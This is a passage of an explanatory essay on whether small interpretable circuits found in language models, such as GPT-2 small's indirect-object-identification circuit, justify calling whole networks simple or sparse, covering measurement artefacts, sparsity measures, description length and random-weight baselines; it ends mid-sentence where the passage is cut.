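# Sampling bias in generalising from analysed circuits to whole neural networks

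## Background: circuits, features and the step from part to whole

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain trained neural networks by working out what their internal components compute. Researchers have analysed a fair number of small pieces of these networks, and many look surprisingly orderly, with a handful of components whose functions can each be described in one sentence. Some researchers conclude that whole networks are simple and sparse in the same way.

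That conclusion generalises from a sample, and researchers rarely draw the sample at random. Sampling bias arises when a sample differs systematically from the population, as when a pollster rings only people who own a landline. If the analysed pieces of a network are tidier than the rest, they make the whole network seem tidier than it is. Judging whether they are tidier requires knowing what the pieces are and how researchers extract them.

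### Inside a transformer

Most of this work concerns transformers, the design behind most current language models. A language model takes in text as tokens (words or fragments of words) and computes a score, called a logit, for every token that could come next. The model assigns higher probabilities to tokens with higher logits.

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the inside of a transformer in terms that circuit research has largely adopted. Each token position has a list of numbers called the residual stream. Each layer reads from the stream and adds its output back, so at any depth the stream is the token's original vector plus the outputs of all earlier layers. Because these outputs are added together, a component in layer 2 can pass information directly to one in layer 9.

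Attention heads and MLP (multilayer perceptron) blocks write to the stream. Attention heads move information between positions. Each head gives a weight to every token so far and copies information from the heavily weighted ones to the current position. MLP blocks work on one position at a time. Each block consists of neurons, which take a weighted sum of the stream and put it through a non-linear function. A block typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, which makes the stream a bottleneck. Elhage and colleagues point out that halfway up a 50-layer model, the neurons in the layers below outnumber the stream's dimensions by a hundred to one.

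The number of parts in a network depends on what counts as a part. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) examines five models with between 2 and 4 billion parameters. These models have between 234 and 1,188 components if each attention head and each whole MLP block counts as one, and between 229,376 and 350,208 if each neuron does.

### What researchers extract, and how they test it

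*Zoom In* (Olah et al., 2020) proposed that studying the connections between neurons can reveal meaningful algorithms in a network's weights. Its research programme rests on three claims: networks contain meaningful features, interpretable circuits connect these features, and similar features and circuits appear in different models.

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, usually as a direction in its activations (the values that its components take on a given input). A circuit is a subset of the components and connections that researchers think causes one behaviour. A module is a group of components that interact strongly with each other and weakly with the rest. Circuits need not be modules, since the attention heads in a circuit may also contribute to many other behaviours.

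Features are hard to read directly from activations because a network represents more features than it has dimensions, which researchers call superposition. A stream with a few hundred dimensions might carry thousands of features as overlapping directions, and one neuron might then respond both to French text and to lists of prices. Researchers usually separate the features with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), an auxiliary network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. Given the activations at the word "Paris", an SAE might return a few dozen active entries out of tens of thousands, one of them for capital cities.

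Researchers find out what a component does by interfering with it. In an ablation, they remove or overwrite its activation and see how the output changes. For example, they might set one head's output to zero and check whether the model still produces the right name. In activation patching, they replace the activation with the value the same component took on a different input. They might run the model on a sentence about Mary, substitute one head's output from a sentence about Alice, and see whether the model's output shifts towards "Alice".

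Faithfulness is the measure of success, and it expresses how closely a circuit reproduces the full network's behaviour on stated inputs. If the full model prefers the right name by 4 units of logit and the circuit alone by 3, the circuit is 75% faithful on the simplest version of the measure. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, use a version that corrects for what the model does with everything ablated:

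f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(G) − m(∅))

Here m is the chosen performance measure, C is the circuit, G is the full model, and ∅ is the model with all circuit components ablated. A score of 1 means the circuit performs as well as the full model, and the score can exceed 1 if the circuit performs better.

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) summarises the practice of earlier circuit papers in three steps. Researchers choose a behaviour, along with a dataset that elicits it and a metric that scores it. They decide how finely to divide the network. Then they patch repeatedly to remove as many components and connections as they can without losing the behaviour. Conmy and colleagues automated the last step and recovered a circuit in GPT-2 small for comparing years (completing "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year).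 The circuit used 68 of the model's 32,000 connections.

### One circuit from start to finish

The best-known circuit comes from GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) investigated how the model completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The natural next word is "Mary", the indirect object, so the task is called indirect object identification (IOI). Three steps are enough to solve it: listing the names so far, removing any name that occurs twice, and outputting the one that is left.

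The test sentences came from 15 templates filled with random first names, places and objects. Each template had two versions, which differed in which name came first. The main metric was the logit difference, which is the right name's logit minus the wrong name's. Across 100,000 sentences, the difference averaged 3.56, and the right name had the higher logit in 99.3% of them.

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output using path patching, a refinement of activation patching that changes what one head sends to one chosen destination and holds the other heads fixed. They took the replacement values from runs of the same templates with three unrelated names, which kept the grammar but removed the answer. They found three heads in layers 9 and 10 that directly raise the correct name's score. These heads attend mostly to "Mary" and copy what they attend to. When they simulated each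 head attending fully to a given name, that name was among the top five outputs more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

Why do these heads look at "Mary" and pass over "John"? Four heads in layers 7 and 8 steer them. From the end of the sentence, those four attend to the second "John" and write a warning that has two ingredients, which name to avoid and which position to avoid. Wang and colleagues separated the ingredients by patching in outputs from doctored sentences, and found that a simple sum fits the results:

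logit difference ≈ 2.31 × (position signal) + 0.99 × (name signal)

Each signal counts as +1 when it is intact and −1 when it is inverted, and the name signal counts as 0 when a random name replaces the original. The average error is 7% of the normal logit difference. The position signal affects the logit difference more than twice as much as the name signal does. When both signals are inverted, the logit for "John" exceeds the logit for "Mary" by about as much as it normally falls below it. Wang and colleagues then traced back one more step and found the heads that first detect the repeated name.

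Knocking out all three heads that copy the name reduced the logit difference by only 5%, because other heads that had been nearly inactive began copying it instead. Including the eight strongest of these backup heads, the circuit contains 26 of the model's 144 heads, in seven groups.

| Group | Heads | What the heads do |
|---|---|---|
| Previous Token | 2 | Copy information about the first "John" to the word after it |
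| Duplicate Token | 3 | At the second "John", find the first one and record its position |
| Induction | 4 | Do the same by another route, using what the Previous Token heads wrote |
| S-Inhibition | 4 | Steer the Name Movers away from "John" |
| Name Mover | 3 | Attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output |
| Negative Name Mover | 2 | Push down the name that they attend to |
| Backup Name Mover | 8 | Take over when the Name Movers are out of action |

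The table simplifies the circuit. Wang and colleagues call three of the Duplicate Token and Induction heads "fuzzy" because their attention patterns fit the label only loosely. Four of the eight backup heads closely resemble Name Movers, and the other four behave in various other ways. Why the model suppresses its own correct answer is speculative; perhaps doing so makes its mistakes less confident.

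In the faithfulness test, which overwrites every head outside the circuit with its average activation, the circuit reaches 87% of the full model's logit difference. A smaller version of 13 heads, without the negative, backup and fuzzy heads, came even closer to the full model, so the test did not detect that half the circuit's heads were missing. A stricter test, completeness, requires that removing the same heads from the circuit and the model affects both equally. The circuit passed when Wang and colleagues removed heads at random or a whole group at a time. But they also report that a search for the most damaging combinations found sets of heads whose removal left the logit differences of circuit and model up to 3.09 apart, compared with the full model's original logit difference of 3.56.

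### What the result covers

The finding concerns one model, one family of sentences and one metric, and each of those limits has turned out to matter.

The logit difference is a comparison between two names and leaves out the rest of the vocabulary. The right name scored higher than the wrong one 99.3% of the time, yet its average probability was 49%. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports that GPT-2 small gets roughly 80% of such prompts right when scored by plain accuracy. A circuit that accounts for the logit difference accounts for the choice between Mary and John, but not necessarily for why the model predicts a name there.

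The 26 heads also do not produce the 87% alone, because Wang and colleagues left all the MLP blocks running and did not analyse them. Knocking out the first MLP block, or all the later ones together, reverses the model's preference, so the heads depend on components that the explanation does not cover. The circuit's sparsity also depends on how heads are counted. Its 26 heads are 18% of the model's 144, but the paper gives a figure of 1.1% because it counts each head separately at every token position.

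The sentences have had the most follow-up. The three-step algorithm should fail when both names occur twice, as they do when a short remark such as "Mary was happy" comes between the trip to the store and John's gift. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues, 2024) found that GPT-2 small still prefers "Mary" about 89% of the time on such prompts. More surprisingly, the circuit on its own did better than the full model on them. Its faithfulness rose from 0.895 on the original sentences to 1.285 with "Mary" twice and 2.586 with "Mary" three times. This happened because the test ablated everything outside the circuit, including the routes by which the repeated "Mary" would have reached the heads that detect duplicates, so the circuit suppressed only "John". The new circuits that Nainani and colleagues found for these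 sentences reused all the original heads and added some connections.

It is less clear whether that makes it one mechanism. Rai and colleagues built variants of the task that differ in syntax, complexity or subject matter, extracted a circuit for each, and tested each circuit on the other variants' sentences. Of the seven pairs they compared in GPT-2 small, six transferred in only one direction and one in neither. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) traced a separate circuit for every prompt and found that GPT-2's circuits depend heavily on the order of the names, which the 2022 study had averaged over. These results fit together if the heads stay roughly the same while the signals between them change. A researcher would then find one circuit by comparing heads but several by comparing signals.

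A high faithfulness score does not show that a circuit is a single mechanism. Rai and colleagues mixed two tasks that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct handles by different mechanisms: adding numbers and recalling which object is in which box. The addition circuit scored −0.17 on the box task, and the box circuit scored 0.12 on addition. A single circuit extracted from the mixture scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the box task, even though it combined two mechanisms.

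The 2022 work remains an unusually detailed account of a real behaviour in a real language model, despite its gaps, many of which it lists. But it describes local simplicity, the simplicity of one part of the network on the inputs for which researchers analysed it. Global simplicity would require a simple account of the whole network over its whole range of inputs.

### From the parts to the whole

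To get from local to global simplicity one needs an argument, and written out it has three premises:

1. **Measurement.** The simplicity found in the analysed parts belongs to the network, and the method did not produce it.
2. **Sampling.** The analysed parts are representative of the parts that nobody has analysed.
3. **Composition.** A network whose parts are simple is simple as a whole.

Conclusion: the network as a whole is simple.

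Each premise can fail while the other two hold. Suppose first that the method makes the analysed parts look simpler than they are. Circuit discovery generally keeps the smallest set of top-ranked connections that reaches a target faithfulness, often 80%. The resulting circuit can still be large, because a computation spread thinly over the network needs many connections to reach the target. But an 80% target lets researchers leave out the last fifth of the behaviour, which may involve the messier parts of the computation. The argument would then fail even if the analysed parts were typical of the network and simple parts always added up to simple wholes.

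Or suppose that Wang and colleagues describe the IOI circuit correctly. GPT-2 small also continues recipes, news reports and poetry, and a correct account of how it picks between two names doesn't show whether anything comparable happens in those tasks. Picking between names could be one of the few tasks for which the network has a tidy mechanism. In that case, the sampling premise fails even though the measurement is correct.

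The composition premise is the easiest to overlook. Even if every behaviour of GPT-2 small had a clean circuit of 26 heads, a full account of the model might be very long. There are more than 10^28 ways to choose 26 heads out of 144, so thousands of behaviours could each have a different small circuit, with every head belonging to hundreds of them. Li and Subramani found some overlap of this kind when they extracted circuits of heads and MLP blocks for six tasks in five models. With one of their two extraction methods, ablating a task's own circuit reduced performance on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more, on average, than ablating another task's circuit. The gap was 29.4 points with circuits made of individual neurons, but few of the same neurons recurred from one example of a task to the next.

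A failed premise would not show that networks are complicated. It would only take away this particular reason for thinking them simple.

Generalising from a circuit to the network that contains it is easily confused with generalising from one network to others. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, treats the second as a sampling problem too, with models as the population, and asks what would justify expecting a circuit found in GPT-2 to exist in other models. For IOI, results so far are mixed. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) compares three models of about a billion parameters. In one, ablating the heads that attend to the previous token cut performance by 82 percentage points, while in another, OLMo, the corresponding ablation improved it by 6. A 370-million-parameter Mamba model, which uses recurrence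 instead of attention, solves the task by shifting names one position forward, according to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026).

Such differences don't answer the part-to-whole question, because two networks could each be simple throughout but in different ways. Agreement between networks doesn't answer it either. Trott followed heads that attend to the previous token through the training of Pythia models, a family of openly available language models, in four sizes with nine random starting points each. The heads emerged at much the same stage in nearly all of them, after roughly 2 billion tokens of text. Even if that regularity held for every language model ever trained, it would concern only one kind of head and wouldn't show what the models' other components do.

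## What it means to call a whole network simple or sparse

"Simple" and "sparse" can each mean several things when applied to a network, and evidence for one meaning may not support another. For example, a network can be sparse in the sense that it uses few of its neurons at a time, but still need all of them. Similarly, a program that is simple in the sense of being short can be hard to understand.

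### Sparse in what?

Activation sparsity means that few units are active on any one input. *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon* (Li, You and colleagues, 2022) measured it in T5-Base, a language model whose MLP neurons output exactly zero when inactive. Training reduced the share of neurons active on a typical token from about half to about 3%, or roughly 90 of the 3,072 in each MLP block.

The network still uses the other 97% of its neurons, but at different times. Li and colleagues ran a trained T5 on 800 stretches of text, about 410,000 tokens, and counted how often each neuron in the first MLP block was active. Every neuron was active at least once, but some 93.5% were active less than a tenth of the time. Results for the other blocks were similar.

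Activations in most newer language models are rarely exactly zero, so researchers measure how many the model can do without. Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*, zeroed the smallest activations on each input and looked for the highest share of zeros at which a model kept 99% of its accuracy. This "critical sparsity" tended to rise with model size in the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families and varied a lot between benchmark tasks. Because the procedure selects which activations to zero separately for each input, a high critical sparsity doesn't identify neurons that could be permanently deleted.

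Weight sparsity means that few of the connections between units have non-zero weights. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained transformers on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after each training step. In their sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 was non-zero. Such a network comes closer than most to being sparse as a whole, because nothing it does depends on a zero weight. But the percentage of non-zero weights depends on how many connections the design allows. Widening the network while keeping the same number of non-zero weights lowers this percentage without removing any working connections.

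Circuit sparsity means that one task needs few components, such as the 26 heads for choosing between Mary and John. Gao and colleagues wrote 20 small tasks, such as deciding whether code should close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they pruned the network as far as they could while holding its loss (its average prediction error) at a target. The circuits in a weight-sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model (one with nearly all its weights non-zero) that predicted code equally well. The quotation-mark circuit had nine connections.

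Sparsity of the whole is a much stronger property: few components are necessary for anything the network does. Circuit sparsity does not add up to it, as a small calculation shows. Suppose a network performs 100 tasks, and each task uses an independent random 5% of the components. A given component has a 95% chance of playing no part in any one task, so the chance that it plays no part in any of them is 0.95 multiplied by itself 100 times, or about 0.6%. The share of components that at least one task uses is therefore

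1 − 0.95^100 ≈ 99.4%

Every circuit in this network is sparse, but together the circuits use almost all of its heads. If each circuit were as large as the one for Mary and John, which uses 18% of the heads, the circuits for 24 tasks would be enough to cover more than 99% of them.

The share of the network that 100 tasks use together depends on how much their circuits overlap, and real circuits are not independent random draws. If all 100 tasks shared the same 5%, none of them would use the other 95%, whereas if no two tasks overlapped, 20 of them would use the whole network. Li and Subramani's results suggest that heads and MLP blocks overlap between tasks far more than individual neurons do. A language model also performs far more than 100 tasks, so the total share it uses could be larger.

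### Counting bits

Sparsity is a count of parts. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, call this kind of simplicity parsimony and point out that it gives a very intricate object the same weight as a trivial one. They also describe two other measures. Description length is the number of bits needed to state an explanation to someone who already holds a given background theory, and Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that outputs the object. The first thousand even numbers have low Kolmogorov complexity because a one-line program prints them, whereas the shortest program for a thousand lottery results is more or less the list itself.

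These measures can disagree with parsimony, and this happens in weight-sparse networks. Gao and colleagues note that the bits needed to specify which weights are non-zero grow roughly as the number of non-zero weights times the logarithm of the total number. Locating 10,000 non-zero weights takes about 114,000 bits if there are 10 million weights in total and about 147,000 if there are 100 million. The second network is ten times sparser, but its description is longer. Gao and colleagues also found that enlarging a model while keeping the number of non-zero weights fixed made its circuits smaller and its predictions better. So the circuits for individual tasks can shrink while the description of the whole network grows.

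An explanation usually leaves something out, and a fair measure has to charge for that. Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, split the cost in two:

total length = length of the explanation + length of the corrections needed to recover what the model really does

"The model computes a mathematical function" is a short and true explanation, but corrections would have to supply all the information about which function it is. Gauderis and colleagues therefore set a limit on error and look for the shortest explanation within it.

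A commenter on *In defense of probably wrong mechanistic models*, an Alignment Forum post by the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger, proposed a similar definition during an argument about how messy networks are. It measures a network's simplicity by the number of bits needed to explain a stated amount of its performance in terms that humans already have. The commenter's example is a model with 100 billion parameters and a loss of 2 nats, and a 300 KB human-readable manual that explains how the model could get to a loss of 2.5 nats.

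A language model's loss is its average surprise, measured in nats. It is calculated as the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A loss of 2 nats corresponds to a typical probability of about 13.5%, and 2.5 nats to about 8.2%. At two bytes per parameter, the model takes up 200 GB. The manual would be about 50,000 words long, more than 600,000 times smaller than the model. Most people would find a network with such a manual remarkably simple.

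The share of the model's performance that the manual explains depends on the baseline. Guessing at random among 50,000 possible tokens gives a loss of 10.8 nats. Measured from there, the manual covers 8.3 of the 8.8 nats that the model gains, or 94%. Measured from a smaller model with a loss of 3 nats, it covers only half of the large model's advantage. The remaining half nat may include much of what people want a large model for, and explaining it could take another 300 KB or another 100 GB. The definition gives a curve, with the length of the explanation on one axis and the performance explained on the other, and a claim that the network is simple is incomplete unless it specifies a point on that curve.

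The manual also has to describe this particular network. A compact text predictor could reach 2.5 nats by a method unrelated to the network's, and it would explain nothing about the network. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) call an explanation behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match the model's. Requiring the intermediate steps to match can only make the manual longer. The commenter observed that networks may well express things in ways that are unnatural to humans.

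### Simple in which language?

The definition specifies terms that humans already have because a description can be short in one language and long in another. The philosopher Nelson Goodman made this problem famous in 1955 with an invented colour. A thing is "grue" if it is green and someone examines it before a certain date, say 2030, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before then. Every emerald that anyone has examined so far is both green and grue. In English, "green" is the simpler hypothesis, because "grue" needs a clause about dates. But in a language whose basic words are "grue" and "bleen" (blue if examined before 2030, otherwise green), "green" is the term that needs the clause, because it means grue if examined before 2030 and otherwise bleen.

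How simple a neuron seems depends on the vocabulary used to describe it. In English, a neuron that responds both to French text and to lists of prices needs a description with an awkward "or". In a language with one word per neuron, a single word describes it, but "French text" needs a formula over many neurons. A sparse autoencoder in effect provides a third vocabulary, with a word for each dictionary feature. This makes descriptions of individual activations much shorter, but the dictionary has tens of thousands of entries, and the total description length must include the bits needed to specify them.

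There is a standard mathematical reply to worries of this sort. According to the invariance theorem, the choice of language can change an object's Kolmogorov complexity only by a bounded amount. For any two general-purpose programming languages,

|K₁(x) − K₂(x)| ≤ c

where K₁(x) and K₂(x) are the lengths of the shortest programs for x in each language. The proof is short. Write a translator that lets a computer running the first language execute programs in the second. Any program in the second language, with the translator stuck on the front, is now a program in the first. The extra length is the length of the translator, which is the same whatever x is. (The constant c is the longer of the two translators, one for each direction.) For ever longer objects, a fixed cost of this kind eventually stops mattering.

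But a trained network has a fixed size, and here the constant may be enormous. Suppose the first language is a bare programming language, and the second is the same language plus everything an educated reader knows. A translator from the second to the first would have to define "sarcasm", "capital city" and "breach of contract" precisely enough for a machine to apply them. Nobody has written one by hand, and the nearest approximation is a large language model. If the translator took up 200 GB, a 300 KB manual in human terms could become a 200 GB program in bare code, as long as the network it was supposed to simplify. The theorem would still hold, but it would be no use for judging how simple this network is.

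Describing a network in human terms avoids this problem by not counting what humans already know towards the description's complexity. That is reasonable if the aim is for humans to understand the network, but it makes simplicity depend on the reader as well as the network. Gauderis and colleagues likewise write that an explanation's complexity depends on the interpreter's goals, prior knowledge and computing power.

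The evidence about description length is also lopsided. No program can compute the Kolmogorov complexity of every object. A short description shows that an object is simple, but failing to find one doesn't show that none exists. A complete and accurate manual would settle whether a network is simple in human terms, but if researchers went years without finding one, they might have been looking in the wrong place.

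### Function, mechanism, training and understanding

Even with the language fixed, "simple" could describe either the network's function, meaning which output goes with which input, or its mechanism, meaning the steps the network takes to get from input to output. Ayonrinde and Jaburi borrow a similar distinction from the neuroscientist David Marr, who separated what a system computes and why from the algorithm it uses, and both from the physical machinery that runs the algorithm.

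Or it might be the training rule. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, write the basic rule on one line:

θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η∇L(θ(t))

Here θ stands for all the network's weights, t counts the training steps, L is the loss and η sets the size of each step. In words, nudge every weight in the direction that reduces the loss, and repeat. Simon and colleagues argue that nothing about this process is hidden, and that the difficulty comes from how the rule interacts with the architecture and the data. The same line of algebra can produce a network that has memorised noise or one that has found an elegant algorithm, so its brevity is no guide to what is inside either of them. (Whether training tends to favour simple solutions is another matter.)

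Finally, an explanation may be easy for humans to follow, which is different from being short. Ayonrinde and Jaburi give the example of a zip file, which is smaller than the document it encodes but no easier to understand.

Three cases show how these notions differ. The first is a lookup table that pairs a million names with random ten-digit numbers. Its mechanism is very simple, since it only has to find the name and read off the number. The function it computes is complex. Each number takes about 33 bits to state, and because the numbers follow no pattern, the whole table needs about 4 MB under even the best encoding. Anyone who studied a few entries would find each of them easy to explain but would learn nothing about the rest.

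The directory is also extremely sparse in use, with one row active per query, so activation sparsity doesn't show that a system has found any regularity. Li and colleagues found experimental evidence for this when they trained an image classifier on pictures with random labels, which it could only get right by memorising them. Fewer than 10% of the neurons in every layer were active on a typical input.

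A cryptographic hash function is the reverse. SHA-256, for example, turns any file into a string of 256 bits by repeatedly shuffling and combining bits. Each operation is elementary, and the program fits on a page or two, so its description length is tiny. Yet changing one letter of the file flips about half of the output bits, and nobody knows how to predict the result except by running the program. A patient reader could follow every step and still be unable to say why a given output bit came out as 1. To someone who saw only the inputs and outputs, the function would look like the random directory. Gauderis and colleagues acknowledge the underlying problem that standard measures of complexity assume an observer with unlimited computing power, which is a poor model of a human being.

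Modular addition is an easier case, and a real network has learned it. The task is to add two numbers and take the remainder after dividing by 113, so 100 + 20 gives 7. A program for this function needs about a dozen characters, while a table of all 12,769 sums would take about 11 KB.

In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out how a small transformer does it. The network does not add the numbers and subtract 113 when the total is too large, as a programmer would. It turns each number into an angle, or rather into several, by winding it round a circle at a handful of different speeds. It then combines the sines and cosines of the angles for a and b to get those of their sum, using the identities from school trigonometry, and scores each candidate answer c by

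cos(w(a + b − c))

where w is the winding speed, a whole-number multiple of 2π/113. The score is exactly 1 when c is the right answer and lower for every other candidate. At any one speed some wrong answers score almost as high, but they are different wrong answers at different speeds, so adding up the scores makes the right one stand out.

So the function is very simple, and the mechanism is fairly simple for a reader who knows trigonometry, but knowing the function would not have led anyone to guess the mechanism. Early in training, the same network, trained by the same rule, had memorised the sums it had seen, and on those sums it computed the same function with a mechanism more like a table. The final weights also have a very short description, which is the training recipe of architecture, sums and random seed. Anyone who runs this recipe on the same setup gets the same weights but learns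 nothing about the circles.

Small tasks don't guarantee agreement about the mechanism either. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi mention two research teams that studied the same model on an algorithmic task and reached explanations that cannot both be true.

### From local to global simplicity

Going from local to global simplicity means extending an explanation both to other parts of the network and to other inputs while keeping it short.

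Gao and colleagues' explanations of the circuits they found leave out many connections. The four components at the centre of the quotation-mark circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, of which the circuit uses nine. In a circuit that counts nested brackets, six components have 283 connections, and parts that the simplified account leaves out have another 1,217. Each component may be doing other jobs through the omitted connections.

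A local explanation can still apply well beyond the examples it came from. The bracket-counting circuit averages a signal over all the preceding text, so Gao and colleagues predicted that a very long list would dilute the signal and make the model fail to detect that it was inside a nested list. The prediction held, and dense models of similar ability failed in the same way.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested generalisation to other inputs on the smallest possible part of a network, a single weight. They sampled non-zero weights from the MLP layers of four models, set each one to zero, and recorded where the model's predictions changed most. A language model then wrote short rules for when the weight matters, for example on verbs of speech such as "called" and "shouted". A rule passed if it applied to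 no more than half of the text, restoring the weight only where the rule applied undid at least 75% of the damage, and restoring it everywhere else undid at most 25%. The last column below counts only weights whose rule passed reliably across ten fresh slices of text.

| Model | Text used to write the rule | One fresh slice | Reliably, over ten fresh slices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
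| Sparse, simple stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, simple stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Dense, general text (Pythia-70m) | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

Weight sparsity clearly makes weights easier to describe, but even in the best of these models, 85% of the sampled weights have no short rule that reliably holds, and in ordinary dense models nearly all lack one. Some of the failures may be due to noise, since many weights have effects almost too small to measure, and a different rule-writer might do better. Single weights may also be the wrong unit of analysis for a dense network. Still, the sparse code model belongs to the family in which Gao and colleagues found their tidy circuits, and a model can evidently have tidy circuits even when most of its working weights can't be described in one line.

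The 15% figure leaves out weights that are exactly zero, which make up about 99% of the code model and are trivial to explain because they do nothing. Counting them would raise the share of weights with a short explanation from 15% to just over 99% without adding to what is known about the network.

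## Whether the simplicity found belongs to the network or to the method

Researchers find small circuits partly because they look for small circuits. This doesn't by itself invalidate the finding, since a metal detector finds only metal and the metal is still in the ground. But the measurement premise requires the result to depend on the network, so the methods would have to produce a visibly different result on a network with no simple mechanisms.

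### How the methods favour sparse results

ACDC, Conmy and colleagues' program for automated circuit discovery, deletes a connection if doing so changes the model's output by less than a threshold the researcher sets. A higher threshold gives a smaller circuit. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues ran ACDC on five Pythia models and found that moving one step up or down their scale of thresholds changed the circuit's size by a factor of two or three.

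A circuit's measured size also depends on how edges are deleted. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, ran ACDC on the Mary-and-John task (IOI) in GPT-2 at one fixed threshold. The average circuit kept 1.09% of the edges when each deleted edge was given its value from a different prompt, and 6.76% when it was set to zero. Zeros probably push later components further from their normal range, so more edges turn out to matter. Both figures are valid, but each partly reflects the deletion method rather than the network alone.

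Sparse autoencoders have sparsity written into their training. The standard version minimises

reconstruction error + λ × (sum of feature activations)

where λ sets the price of activity. A common variant, TopK, drops the penalty and simply keeps the k largest activations on each input. *Beyond Black Boxes*, a 2025 paper about a transformer trained on recordings of brain activity, is open about the purpose: *Beyond Black Boxes* (2025) uses a TopK autoencoder "to impose interpretability" on the model's activations. If k is 32, no input can have more than 32 active features, whether the activations come from a trained network, an untrained one or a random number generator. The count of active features therefore carries no information about the network. The useful questions are how well those 32 features reconstruct the activations and whether they mean anything.

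Researchers select again when they label what they have found. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, traced how Llama 3.1 8B Instruct names the capital of the state containing Dallas. The automatic procedure returned 257 neurons. They picked 23 of these by hand that had particularly meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". The descriptions came from an earlier project, where a language model wrote 20 candidates for each neuron and the researchers kept the one that best predicted when the neuron was active. A diagram of 23 neurons is much easier to follow than one of 257, but the other 234 also had high scores for their influence on the answer.

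So these methods would tend to give a sparse result whatever the network was like. To find out how much of the sparsity comes from the network, researchers need to run the same methods on something that should contain no learned mechanism.

### What the methods find in untrained networks

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. The standard analysis of the time found places in the salmon's brain whose activity predicted the emotional situations. The neuroscientists had tested many places without correcting for the number of tests, so some matched by chance.

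In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) argue that interpretability has similar problems. Their equivalent of the dead salmon is BERT, a language model from 2018, with its trained weights replaced by random ones. They ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it and averaged the activations over each sentence. Several of the activations' main directions of variation correlated with whether the review was positive or negative, at the 5% significance level. A simple classifier trained on the activations also predicted sentiment better than chance.

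Sparse autoencoders have the same weakness. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) reports that autoencoders trained on transformers with random weights still produced features that looked interpretable. Such metrics usually have a language model describe a feature from texts that activate it, then check whether the description predicts which other texts will activate it. If features from an untrained network score about as well, a high score is no evidence that the network learned the feature.

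An untrained network has learned nothing, but it can still have interpretable features. Their simplicity is real, but it comes from the meaningful text the network receives. Random weights turn each token into its own vector, so the activations at "Paris" resemble each other from one sentence to the next. An autoencoder can devote a feature to them, and the description "the word Paris" will predict that feature very well. Similarly, a classifier can detect traces of "awful" and "wonderful" in the network's activations.

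Méloux and Dirupo's paper turns untrained networks into a statistical test. A researcher applies the same method to the trained network and to B copies with fresh random weights, scores each result, and computes

p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as well as the trained network) / (B + 1)

In their experiments B was 20, so the smallest possible p was 1/21, or about 0.048. The trained network therefore had to beat all 20 copies to pass at the 5% level. Méloux and colleagues tried this on three tasks that use a classifier or a similar simple predictor:

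| What the predictor reads from the activations | Trained network compared with random copies |
|---|---|
| Sentiment of a film review (BERT) | No layer passes, although every layer easily beats random guessing |
| Part of speech (BERT) | Only the middle layers pass |
| Latitude and longitude of a place (Pythia-160m) | The final layers pass |

BERT may have learned something about sentiment despite the sentiment result. One good random copy out of 20 is enough to fail the test, and the trained network's advantage grew in the later layers. In the geography task, the random copies kept the trained embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens at the input), and only the layers above were random. The embeddings already held some information about where places are, so the test measured what those layers added.

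A random baseline can rule out one explanation of a result, that the method would have produced it from the architecture and the data without any training. If the random network scores as well as the trained one, the score isn't evidence of learned structure, though the structure may be there and a better measure might find it. If the trained network scores better, training made a difference, but the proposed explanation of the network could still be wrong, be one of many that fit, or describe only the simplest part of what training produced. The dead-salmon paper calls removing such artefacts "a very low bar".

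The untrained network is also an awkward baseline for circuits, because it can't choose between Mary and John and so has no task performance for a circuit to reproduce. A more natural comparison is with random sets of the same number of edges in the trained network, though one could also test whether a small circuit reproduces the untrained network's meaningless outputs.

The paper's larger proposal is to treat an explanation like any other quantity that scientists estimate from data. A pollster who estimates support for a party also gives a margin of error. For an explanation, a researcher would first fix which questions it has to answer (for example, what happens to the output if one ablates a given head), what form it may take (for example, a set of edges), and how to score a wrong answer. The best explanation e is then the one with the lowest average error:

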